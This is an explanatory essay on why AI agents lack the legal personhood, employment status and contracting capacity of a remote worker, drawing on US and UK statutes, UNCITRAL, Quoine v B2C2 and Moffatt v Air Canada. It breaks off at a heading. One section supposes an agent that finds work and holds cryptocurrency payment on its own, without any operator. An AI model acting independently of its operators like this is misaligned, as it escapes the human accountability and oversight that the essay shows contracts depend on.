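# Legal personhood, contracts and employment: what an AI agent lacks that a remote worker has

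## What does a remote worker's legal identity do?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. Researchers and AI companies often compare these systems' abilities with those of a remote worker, a person who does a whole job through a computer. The comparison is about skill, but a remote worker also has legal status. An employer can hire her, a client can hold her to a contract, and a state registry can list her as the owner of a company. She can also sue if someone fails to pay her. An AI agent that does the same work has no legal status of its own.

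### The remote-worker comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in June 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his series of essays on the future of AI. He imagined an agent that joins a company, messages colleagues, submits code and works on its own for weeks to finish a large project. He wrote that the chatbots of the time lacked knowledge of the particular company, the ability to work on one problem for a long time, and the use of a computer. He called the lack of company knowledge the "onboarding problem", and proposed to solve it by letting the model take in the firm's documents and message history. For a human recruit, onboarding also means signing a contract, showing identity papers and going on the payroll, none of which Aschenbrenner includes in his list of what the chatbots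 lacked.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar comparison in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defined "powerful AI" partly as having all the "interfaces" of "a human working virtually", including text, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. Through them the system can give directions to people and order materials. Amodei repeated the definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. But ordering materials requires a buyer who owes the price, and the definition doesn't specify who that is.

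To find out how much work the comparison covers, a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, used the language model GPT-4o to label every job task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. A task counted as remote if a person could do it entirely from home with digital tools and an internet connection. The researcher then checked a small random sample of the labels by hand. About 34% of tasks were remote, but all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were in 18%. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had earlier estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, based on survey answers about working conditions, such as whether people in an occupation work outdoors every day. Epoch AI suggests that their estimate was higher because they wrote during the 2020 pandemic, when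 people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person.

The 34% is a rough figure because the manual check was so small, but its precision matters less here than the fact that it reflects only where work can be done. Signing a supply contract would count as remote work because it can be done from a laptop, but the signature is worth nothing unless it commits somebody. Epoch AI's economic model also leaves out whether a worker can make binding commitments. It counts each AI as an additional remote worker, and in it US output at least doubles if AI multiplies the number of remote workers by a hundred or more.

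*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) makes the most literal comparison between AI agents and remote workers by testing agents on real freelance jobs. Each of its 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, includes a written brief, input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its version as the commissioned work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

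The 358 freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited for these projects had verified Upwork accounts, with an average of 89 earlier jobs and about $23,000 in earnings on the site. They had already found clients, agreed prices and collected money, whereas the agent starts with the brief in hand. Scale AI helped to build the benchmark, and its page *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists direct client interaction among the things that the projects leave out. One of the official measures, "dollars earned", adds up what the human professionals' versions cost for every project that an agent completes successfully, although nobody pays the agent.

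A test of skill can reasonably leave out legal standing. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such tests for Epoch AI and concluded that even very high scores would not show that AI can replace whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent receives one prompt and returns one set of files, with no back-and-forth with a client and no wider business around the task. A better benchmark could add both, but the agent would still have no legal standing, because performing well does not confer it.

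An AI agent's lack of legal identity hardly matters for the way most people use AI at work today. One in five US workers delegates work to AI, according to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, which reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults. These workers keep the job, the contract and the salary, and the agent needs none of them. The lack of legal identity becomes a problem when the agent is supposed to replace the worker.

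### Legal persons, capacity and proof

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Human beings are legal persons from birth, and lawyers call them natural persons to distinguish them from companies and other organisations. A company becomes a legal person usually by registering with a government office. It can then own property, owe money and go to court in its own name, separately from its owners.

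Legal capacity is narrower than legal personhood, because it is a legal person's power to do a particular legal act, such as making a contract or bringing a lawsuit. A person may have some capacities without others. A child is a legal person but cannot do every legal act that an adult can, and a corporation can sue and own land but cannot hold public office. Anyone who wants to deal with an entity therefore has to ask both whether it is a legal person and whether it can do the act in question.

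Legal personhood does not depend on intelligence. A newborn baby is a legal person, and since 2017 so is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which Māori of the Whanganui tribe regard as an ancestor. A company's board of directors is typically not a legal person, however capable its members are. It acts for the company, which holds the rights and owes the debts. Completing every project in the Remote Labor Index perfectly would not change an AI agent's legal status.

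A remote worker has both standing in law and the means of proving who she is, two things that people often confuse. The United Nations distinguishes them. Under Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has a right to recognition as a person before the law. Proof of legal identity is a credential, such as a birth certificate or an identity card, that national law accepts as showing who someone is. Definitions of "legal identity" differ, so it is safer to speak of standing and proof. The UN's working definition ties legal identity to the registration of a birth, while Marskell, of the World Bank's Identification for Development programme, says it begins at birth whether or not any proof exists. Manby, in *‘Legal Identity for All’ and Statelessness*, writes of the "immense complexity" of defining it.

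The World Bank estimated that about one billion people had no proof of legal identity, according to Global Issues' *Proving who you are* (2023). Life without papers is hard because banks and employers ask for them, but these people are still persons in law. A government that registers them late is recording a status they already had.

Someone using a stolen passport may pass an identity check, and a firm hiring by video call may believe it has hired the woman in the photograph. But she has promised nothing, and when the work goes wrong the firm will find her and learn that she has never heard of it. If a human thief used the passport, the firm could in principle track down and sue the thief. If an AI agent used it, whatever passed the check is neither a natural nor a legal person. By default an agent has neither identity papers nor legal personhood, and getting the papers would not make it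 a legal person.

Xu (2026) similarly observes in *The Agent Economy* that agents have no passports or social security numbers, and that everything they do in the economy depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Xu proposes letting agents create their own identities on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. An agent would generate a secret key and a matching public key, then sign messages with the secret one. Anyone could use the public key to check that the same key-holder had signed them all. This answers the problem of proof by giving the agent a stable name to which a record of past work can attach.

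A key does much less to give an agent legal standing, since no court can order a key to pay damages. Xu accepts that agents cannot be sued and would replace the court with a program that holds the client's payment and releases it when the work meets conditions fixed in advance. That seems workable for a computation whose result a machine can verify, but much freelance work cannot be checked that way. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.25%. A payment program that relied on such a judge would pay for a lot of work that the client would have rejected.

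### Maya's contract, company and unpaid invoice

Maya is a hypothetical freelance software developer. A US logistics firm hires her to build a stock-tracking system remotely for $18,000, in three payments of $6,000. She signs the contract in her own name. A few months later, as she takes on more clients, she registers a company. She delivers the finished system, but the firm refuses to make the last payment.

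When the firm hires Maya, it asks for her name, address, taxpayer number and bank details. (If it were hiring her as an employee, it would also have to check her identity and right to work.) The arrangement gives Maya a right to payment and the firm a way to find her. The firm is about to give a stranger access to its servers, and if she disappears with the customer database, its lawyers and the police can start their search with a real name and address.

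The contract adds Maya's promise to deliver by a certain date, keep the firm's data confidential and hand over the rights in the code. If she breaks that promise, the firm can claim compensation from her savings and perhaps her later income. This makes it reasonable for the firm to turn away other developers and plan its warehouse around her delivery date. Her legal standing does not guarantee that the firm will be paid. A developer with no savings is bound as firmly as a rich one, but a client who wins a case against her may collect nothing.

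Maya's company is a limited liability company, or LLC, a US company form whose owners can arrange its management largely as they like. It is a legal person separate from her, so it can sign contracts with new clients, hold a bank account, own the software tools she reuses across jobs, and carry on if she sells it. Her clients deal with a company that has its own assets, a public entry in a state register and a named recipient for legal papers. But if the company fails to deliver, they can normally claim only against what it owns, not against Maya's house, so a careful client or lender sometimes asks the owner to guarantee the debt personally.

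Maya signed before she registered the company, so the claim to the remaining $6,000 is hers. She can demand payment from the firm in writing, and if it still refuses, she can ask a court to order it to pay. If the firm ignores the order, the court can enforce it against the firm's bank account.

The legal standing that lets Maya take the firm to court also benefits the firm, though less obviously. It lets the firm bring its own claim against her if the system is defective, and it gives the firm a reason to settle. If the two sides agree on $4,500, the firm pays because Maya can give up the remaining $1,500 for good, and a court would hold her to that. The firm would have no such reason to settle with someone who had no claim to give up.

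Few disputes over freelance work reach a judge. Hardly any freelancer would sue over $200, the median price in the Remote Labor Index, and the marketplace's ratings and control over payments probably do more than the threat of a lawsuit to keep both sides honest. At $6,000, the possibility of a lawsuit starts to affect how a client behaves, even if nobody files one.

Each of Maya's steps raises a question about an AI agent that does the same work:

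| Step | Legal function | What the other side gains | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm hires and pays Maya | Employment and pay | Someone it can find | Can an AI agent be hired? |
| Maya signs the contract | Binding promises | Someone it can hold to a promise, with her own property at stake | Can an AI agent make a binding contract? |
| Maya registers an LLC | Ownership through a company | A lasting party with its own assets and a public address for legal papers | Can an AI agent register and run a company? |
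| Maya claims the unpaid $6,000 | Suing and being sued | Someone whom a court can order to pay, and whose settlement is final | Can an AI agent sue or be sued? |

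## Can an AI agent be hired?

A US firm cannot make an AI agent its employee, because under US employment law only a human being can be one. It can't hire an agent as an independent contractor either, because a contractor must be a legal person, such as a human being or a company. Firms that say they have hired an agent have bought a service or are running a model themselves.

### The paperwork for an employee

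Suppose the logistics firm likes Maya's work and offers her a permanent remote job. The firm must complete Form I-9, as US employers must for everyone they hire to work in the country, including citizens, according to *I-9, Employment Eligibility Verification*, a page from the US immigration agency, USCIS. Maya attests that she is allowed to work and shows documents such as a passport, and the firm has to judge whether they look genuine. She must finish her part by her first day, and the firm has three business days to finish its own, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Because the job is remote, the firm may be able to inspect the documents over a live video call, an option the government opened in 2023 to employers enrolled in E-Verify, its online checking system.

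The employee has to tick one of four statuses on the form: US citizen, noncitizen national, permanent resident, or other noncitizen with permission to work. None of them fits an AI agent, even though it could type something into every box. According to the instructions in USCIS's *Employment Eligibility Verification*, the form covers only people hired to work in the United States, so a firm can employ a programmer who lives and works in Portugal without it. Running an AI agent on a server abroad still would not allow it to be an employee.

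The firm also needs Maya's Social Security number for the yearly wage statement it sends to her and the government. She fills in a Form W-4 so the firm can work out how much federal income tax to withhold from each paycheck. The firm also deducts her share of Social Security and Medicare taxes and pays a matching amount. The government uses her number to record her earnings, and later bases her pension on that record. An agent has no earnings to record and will never claim a pension.

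These forms follow from employment and do not create it. The firm would still owe Maya her wages if it neglected all of them. Completing them for an agent would involve making false statements and would not make the agent an employee.

### Why an employee has to be an "individual"

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 is the main federal law on minimum wages and overtime. Its *Congressional finding and declaration of policy* in the U.S. Code refers to the minimum standard of living that workers need for their "health, efficiency, and general well-being". The act defines an employee as "any individual employed by an employer". Its definition of "person" is much wider and includes partnerships, associations and corporations, any of which can be an employer. Maya's LLC could therefore employ someone, but it could never be anyone's employee. The federal law against age discrimination uses nearly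 the same definition of an employee, "an individual employed by any employer" (*29 USC 630*).

Neither law explicitly requires an individual to be human, but courts have read the word that way in other statutes. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), a case about torture, the US Supreme Court held that "individual" ordinarily means a natural person. A federal appeals court relied on that ruling in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) in deciding that an AI system could not be the inventor on a patent. A court deciding whether software can be an employee would very probably read the word the same way, because Congress wrote the wage law to protect people's living standards.

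British law excludes AI agents in a similar way. Section 230 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 defines an employee as "an individual who has entered into or works under" a contract of employment. Minimum wage law uses the same definition, which the UK tax authority quotes in its manual at *NMWM05040*. The UK also has a broader category, the "worker", which includes some self-employed people, but a worker must also be an individual and must undertake to do the work "personally". This excludes both Maya's company and any software she runs.

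Employment status gives a human being both rights and duties. A US employer owes most employees a minimum wage and overtime pay, may not discriminate against them on grounds such as age or race, and pays for unemployment insurance and, in nearly every state, for insurance against injuries at work. British workers get paid holiday, rest breaks, protection against unlawful deductions from their wages and the right to be enrolled in a workplace pension, according to LITRG, which gives tax guidance to people on low incomes. In return, employees pay tax on their wages. They also have to follow reasonable instructions and keep the firm's secrets, and can lose the job if they don't.

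Employment law assumes a worker who can receive a benefit or feel a loss. Unemployment insurance replaces income that a person was living on, and wages have to belong to someone. A firm can run an agent through the night without paying overtime and switch it off without notice. This makes the agent cheap, but the firm can't threaten it with the loss of a livelihood. If the agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the firm will have to seek compensation from the vendor or its own staff.

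### Contractors and freelance platforms

Maya's original arrangement, as a contractor, took less paperwork. Firms do not complete a Form I-9 for independent contractors, and a contractor need not be human. The logistics firm asked her for a Form W-9, on which a US contractor gives a name, an address and a taxpayer number, and certifies under penalty of perjury that the number is correct. An individual usually gives a Social Security number, while a corporation gives the number the tax authority issued to it. If a contractor gives no number, the firm generally must withhold 24% of the payment and send it to the government.

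An agent has neither kind of number. It could enter the number of its operator, the person or company that runs it, but then the operator is the contractor and must declare the income. The account that receives the firm's $6,000 instalments will also belong to a human being or an organisation, because US banks must identify their customers before opening an account.

Freelance marketplaces also check identity themselves, because client and freelancer may never meet. Upwork, the source of most projects in the Remote Labor Index, can ask freelancers for a government photo ID and compare it with a live image of their face. This check is stricter than the tax form, where a company's name would be enough. An operator could pass it and then have an agent do the work. That may be ordinary delegation or fraud, depending on what the client agreed to. Either way, the marketplace has admitted the operator,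 and the ratings and earnings build up in the operator's name.

### What firms do when they "hire" an agent

A firm that wants an agent's work avoids these difficulties by never treating the agent as a party to a contract. It pays a software company a subscription or a fee for the computing the agent uses. Or it downloads an openly available model, runs it on its own machines, and pays for the hardware and electricity. When a firm takes on a temp through a staffing agency, the agency keeps a margin and passes the rest to the worker, whereas an AI vendor pays nothing to the agent. The British sense of "hire", as in hiring a van, describes the transaction better than the American sense of employing someone.

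Some firms nevertheless call AI agents employees, and the New York bank BNY does so more than most. Its chief executive, Robin Vince, said in October 2025 that a "digital employee" is a bundle of agents with a login ID and an email address, so that "it can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment" (Axios, *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*, 2025). One finds a flaw in the bank's code, writes a patch and submits it to a manager for approval (HR Grapevine, 2025). Another is nicknamed Payment Pete. Vince said that a digital employee has a human manager who trains it and checks its work, and compared this to a performance review (Anand and Bautzer, *Les banques de Wall Street multiplient les assistants numériques*). The bank's head of payment operations oversees thousands of people and nine digital employees, some of which do jobs that people did the year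 before (Picker and Shah, *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, 2026).

BNY's AI software has a login that gives it access to the bank's systems and a manager who answers for what it does there, but neither amounts to an employment contract. The shareholder letter in BNY's *Annual Report 2025* defines digital employees as "multi-agentic AI solutions". It also describes stock awards, retirement contributions, a health plan and access to therapy, all for the human staff. The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices* reports that the digital employees have badge numbers but that the bank doesn't pay them.

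Firms also count agents less carefully than they count people. BNY's annual report gave the number of digital employees as 134. In March 2026 an executive at one of its subsidiaries told a conference that there were 160, the same figure the annual report gave for a separate category, "enterprise AI solutions". By August the number was "over 140", according to Axios' *BNY CEO tells incoming analysts to embrace AI* (2026). The head of the consulting firm McKinsey said it had a total staff of 60,000, made up of 40,000 people and 20,000 agents, then said there were closer to 25,000 agents, as IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* recounts. McKinsey is unlikely to miscount its human staff by 5,000, since each person has a payslip and a tax record. It isn't even clear what counts as one agent, because an engineer can split a system into three or merge it with another in an afternoon.

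BNY has given some of its digital employees, which are software, work that its people used to do. A bank can do this and still keep its total staff steady. BNY said in October 2025 that AI would not affect its headcount, and it discussed putting some of the expected efficiencies into growth in its annual report.

### Can an agent take the work without the job?

One objection, illustrated by BNY's digital employees, is that it makes little difference whether software can be an employee if a bank can move its payment clerks' work to it anyway. The bank can stop advertising the clerks' jobs without hiring the agent.

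Gregor Schubert, an economist at UCLA, has looked for signs of this in remote work. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) uses a database of nearly all US online job postings to examine whether firms that hired more remote staff during the pandemic went on to adopt more generative AI. A simple comparison would mislead, because a firm that likes new technology might do both. Schubert therefore isolated the remote hiring that came from outside pressure. A firm had to offer remote work to compete for people if its staff could work from home and it recruited in cities where many other employers' staff could too. Schubert used 2019 data on that combination to predict each firm's remote hiring in 2021 and 2022, while controlling for the two factors separately.

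When the remote share of a firm's job postings rose by 10 percentage points, the share that mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024 rose by 0.4 points. Between occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points. These are large effects for the period, since only about 0.1% of the average firm's postings mentioned generative AI. This seems to be partly because remote work pushed firms to hire data specialists and managers, who then made AI easier to introduce. The effect was more than twice as large at firms that had ordered staff back to the office. Schubert takes such orders as a sign that remote work was going badly, which would give a firm more reason to automate it.

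Job postings that mention generative AI are still for human workers, so none of this shows that AI took anyone's work. An earlier draft, *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2025), came closer to showing that. It compared the tenth of firms whose jobs were most exposed to generative AI with a weighted mix of less exposed firms whose remote hiring had followed the same trend until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. After that, the remote share of postings at the exposed firms fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The share had been 18.2%, so this was a drop of about 19%. Total postings also fell, and remote ones fell faster, which suggests that the firms were doing more than calling people back to the office.

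The 19% estimate has been repeated more widely than it should be. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* describes it as a fall in the number of remote postings, but it is a fall in their share of all postings. The August 2026 version of the paper leaves the estimate out of its main text and reports lower figures for AI adoption than the draft's 0.6 points across firms and 2.2 within them. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back sharply, and matching firms on their earlier remote hiring may not remove the effect of that slump. The data also end in September 2024, when agents could do little work unsupervised, so they can't show how the much more capable agents of 2026 are affecting remote hiring.

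Even so, the objection holds for firms that run agents themselves. A bank that wants software to check payment instructions needs a login for it and somebody to supervise it, and the software's lack of legal standing is not a problem for the bank. If agents keep improving, they could take over a great deal of remote work this way without ever becoming employees. But in all these cases a firm has decided to hand over the work, and an agent that had to find work for itself would be in a much weaker position.

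### An agent looking for work on its own

An agent with no operator willing to lend it a name can write a persuasive application, and it could probably do some of the jobs well enough to satisfy a client. But it can't sign up on a marketplace that checks a photo ID and the applicant's face. A client who found it some other way would ask for a W-9, which it couldn't complete. Even a client who skipped the form would need somewhere to send the money, and any bank account would belong to someone else. The account's owner could spend the balance or lose it to creditors, and the agent would have no right to get it back.

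An AI agent could be paid in cryptocurrency without a bank account. Some cryptocurrency projects pay human contributors for code while knowing only their username and wallet address, the equivalent of an account number. An agent that held the secret key to a wallet could collect its pay in the same way. In practice it could also keep the pay, since nobody can move the tokens without the key. A client who asks only for an address cannot tell whether a person controls it.

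The human contributor owns her tokens and owes tax on them, and she can give her real name to claim an unpaid fee or to change the tokens into dollars at an exchange that asks for identification. The agent has only the key, and no real name under which to make a claim if a client doesn't pay or a thief copies the key. It would also be limited to clients willing to hire an anonymous stranger, most of whom are in the cryptocurrency business. A logistics firm would be foolish to give an anonymous contractor access to its servers.

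## Can an AI agent make a binding contract?

An AI agent can make a contract that a court will enforce, but the agent will not be a party to it and will have no rights or obligations under it. Suppose the logistics firm that hired Maya runs a purchasing agent that orders 200 barcode scanners from a supplier's website at $150 each. Nobody at the firm sees the order until the scanners arrive. The firm still owes the supplier $30,000, and the supplier owes the firm scanners that work.

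People who ask whether AI agents can make contracts often confuse two questions: whether the contract is valid, and who its parties are. Lawyers used to worry more about validity, because a contract normally requires two parties to agree on terms and intend a legal commitment, and it seems odd to say that a firm agreed to an order it knew nothing about. US legislators addressed this problem around 2000 with online shops and stock-control systems in mind, and the same rules now apply to AI agents.

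### The US rules on "electronic agents"

The main US text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for the states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Four of its sections determine what happens to the order for scanners.

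Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a human being reviewing each step. The purchasing agent easily fits this definition. The official comment calls such a program a tool of the person who employs it. Under the act, a "transaction" takes place between two or more "persons", a term that covers human beings, companies and other legal or commercial entities. A program can therefore carry out a transaction but can't be a party to it.

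Section 14 makes the contract valid. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing, and an electronic agent can also form one with a human. The comment locates the missing intention in "the programing and use of the machine". The firm intended to buy equipment when it set up an agent for that purpose and let it run.

Section 9 determines who the buyer is by attributing a message or signature to a person if it was that person's act. Under the comment, what a person's electronic agent does counts as the person's own act. One of the drafters' examples is a computer that sends a purchase order in its owner's name when stock runs low. The supplier may still have to prove that the order came from the firm's agent and not an impostor, and it can use the login, the payment details or any other security procedure to do so.

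Section 10 treats a person's errors more leniently than an AI agent's. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 on an automated website can cancel if the site gave her no chance to correct the mistake. She has to tell the seller promptly, follow its instructions for returning the goods, and have had no benefit from them. If the purchasing agent makes the same mistake, this right doesn't apply. Unless the two firms had agreed on an error-checking procedure, the ordinary law of mistake decides whether the buyer can get out of the contract.

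The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies to interstate and foreign commerce, including in New York. *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, in the U.S. Code, bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (subsection 7001(h)). The rule assumes that such a person exists but provides no way to identify them.

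The phrase "electronic agent" is misleading. In ordinary law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can commit the principal to a contract. A sales manager, for example, is her company's agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, requires both principal and agent to be persons. A comment to its section 1.04 adds that a computer program can be neither. The program is an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the apparent consensus among lawyers.

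The logistics firm's software is therefore not its legal agent, and the rules about how much authority a sales manager has apply to the software only by analogy, if at all. An AI agent also can't be a principal, so it can't appoint a human broker or lawyer to sign contracts on its behalf. If a person did sign at an AI agent's request, the other side would either have a contract with that person or have no contract.

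The drafters of UETA foresaw programs that would learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves. Their comment lets courts consider such abilities when interpreting the definition of an electronic agent, but doesn't specify how. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (August 2026), technology lawyer David Hoppe wrote that US law attributes everything an AI agent does to a person or company, but that a court "will eventually decide" whether to enforce an agent's agreements. For now, the case for enforcing them rests on the wording of the statutes and on rulings about simpler programs.

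### The United Nations model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, wrote its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* with AI in mind. It adopted the text in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025), but a model law has no force until a country enacts it. The Commonwealth has drafted its own model law to make enactment easier for its members, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

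The model law agrees with UETA that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The guide describes automated systems as tools without legal personality, and avoids the word "autonomous" in case it implies that the systems have a will of their own.

The model law goes into more detail about who is bound. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. Such agreements are common on trading platforms, and the European Law Institute is working on standard terms for other businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of these terms. Without an agreed procedure, article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide interprets this as the person with the strongest link to the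 action, and suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

This helps with a common arrangement that UETA's drafters had less reason to consider. The logistics firm may rent its purchasing agent from a software vendor, which in turn pays an AI company for the underlying model. All three have some influence over what the agent does. Under article 7, the logistics firm would almost certainly be the buyer of the scanners, because it was using the agent to buy equipment. If the software was faulty, the firm might have a claim against the vendor, but that wouldn't affect the supplier.

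Under article 7, a firm also can't deny attribution of a contract just by showing that it never expected its agent to make one. Under the optional article 8, however, the other side may not rely on an action if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the best-known case on contracts between programs, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what to do about a sale made at an absurd price without any human knowing about it. The outcome depended on what the other side should have known.

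Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main trader on it. Its trading software kept the market active by constantly offering to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update that software, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new offers. Six days later, so few offers were left that the exchange's systems wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, as people who might be unable to repay. The systems then automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

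The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose own program ran with little human help. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, to use when it had too few offers to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, citing the exchange's terms, which made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the sales had never been valid, because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had taken advantage of it. Singapore law can release a party who makes a serious mistake about a contract's terms if the other side knew of the mistake, or if it should have known of it and behaved unconscionably.

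But nobody at B2C2 had known anything when the trades went through. Quoine suggested imagining that the traders had met on an exchange floor just before the sale. The majority rejected this as artificial, since the traders had chosen to let their programs deal without a final human check. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the judges looked at what its programmer had known. They asked whether, when he set the price, Boonen knew or had good reason to know that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such a buyer. They also counted anything he learned before the sale, so a trader who discovers a flaw can't profit by leaving the program running.

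Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges upheld the finding that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. The majority decided that Boonen had not set out to exploit anyone. They also found that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the sale. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let the reversal stand because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised that something had gone badly wrong.

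The ruling doesn't bind US courts, but it supports the position in UETA that programs can form a contract without anyone knowing its terms. The ruling's method for dealing with mistakes is much harder to apply to an AI agent, because most agents now run on language models, which can respond differently to the same request, and no programmer chooses the prices they offer. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* is about this problem.

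The operator's instructions are probably the nearest equivalent to Boonen's code. If the logistics firm tells its agent to look for suppliers who have mispriced their goods, a court could easily find that the firm meant to exploit mistakes. That finding is harder to make if the firm asks only for cheap scanners and the agent works out that a supplier has left a zero off the price. No human knew about the error, but the agent may have described it in plain English in its log. *Quoine* doesn't settle whether a court should treat that log as the firm's knowledge. There is a good argument that it should, since otherwise firms could exploit other people's mistakes by leaving the job to software and not reading the logs.

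### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in its defence that its chatbot was independent of it. After a death in the family in 2022, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

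The tribunal decided *Moffatt* on the ground that Air Canada had carelessly given false information, so it did not have to decide whether the chatbot's answer was a term of the contract. The case comes up often in discussions of AI contracts, but it is a small-claims decision, which other courts need not follow. Still, it shows what a company might gain if its software counted as a separate person. Moffatt would have had a claim against a chatbot with no money, and Air Canada would have kept the fare.

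### Does the software need to be a person?

Before there were AI agents of the present kind, some legal scholars had proposed making software a legal person in order to explain how it could form contracts. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, argued that this was unnecessary. They set out five ways in which the law could treat a contracting program, and compared who would lose money under each if the program behaved erratically:

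| How the law treats the program | Why the operator has a contract | Who bears the loss from erratic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| As a tool | Whatever the program does is the operator's act | The operator, who may have a claim against the designer |
| As a standing offer | The operator offers to honour deals that anyone makes through the program | The other side, if it could not reasonably think the operator would agree |
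| As a sign of agreement | The operator appears to agree, whatever it privately thinks | The other side, on the same condition |
| As a legal agent but not a person | The program stays within its authority | The other side, if the program clearly exceeds its authority |
| As a legal person | The program stays within its authority | The program, if it has any money |

The first four arrangements all produce a valid contract without making the program a person. Even the fourth is possible, despite the rule in the *Restatement*. Chopra and White point out that slaves in ancient Rome could make contracts for their masters although Roman law did not regard the slaves as persons. Personhood would add only the right to sue a program that had exceeded its authority. They consider this a small gain, since people rarely bring such claims against human agents, and it is unclear where a program would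 get the money to pay. If many copies of a program were working together, it would also be hard to say which one was the person.

Chopra and White thought the tool approach would last for some time because it was convenient and generally fair. They expected it to work less well as programs became less predictable, and their later book (2011) suggested that the law would eventually need to recognise very independent programs as persons. But their basic argument is convincing for any agent that works for somebody. The order for scanners already has a buyer and a seller, and adding the purchasing agent as a third party would not help the supplier.

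Desai and Riedl (2025) go further in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, arguing that legal personhood for software would do harm. Desai is a law professor and Riedl a computer scientist, both at Georgia Tech. They think it is a mistake to equate software with a human agent just because law and computer science both use the word "agent". If software became a legal person, it might acquire rights, and the companies behind it might escape liability, as Air Canada tried to do. Companies would then have less reason to prevent errors.

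Agency law discourages a human agent from misbehaving by making her liable to her principal and letting the principal dismiss her. Desai and Riedl argue that software needs different controls. An AI agent usually buys things by sending requests through another company's API, a fixed channel that accepts only certain kinds of request. The supplier's system or the user's bank can refuse an order above $10,000, whatever the agent does. Desai and Riedl would still use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. For example, a human agent must be loyal to her principal, and developers could train an AI agent not to favour a seller at its user's expense.

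For ordinary purchases this seems right. A spending limit at the bank protects the firm better than a right to sue its own software would. But somebody has to set the limit and take responsibility for the payments it allows, so these controls also depend on the agent having an operator.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

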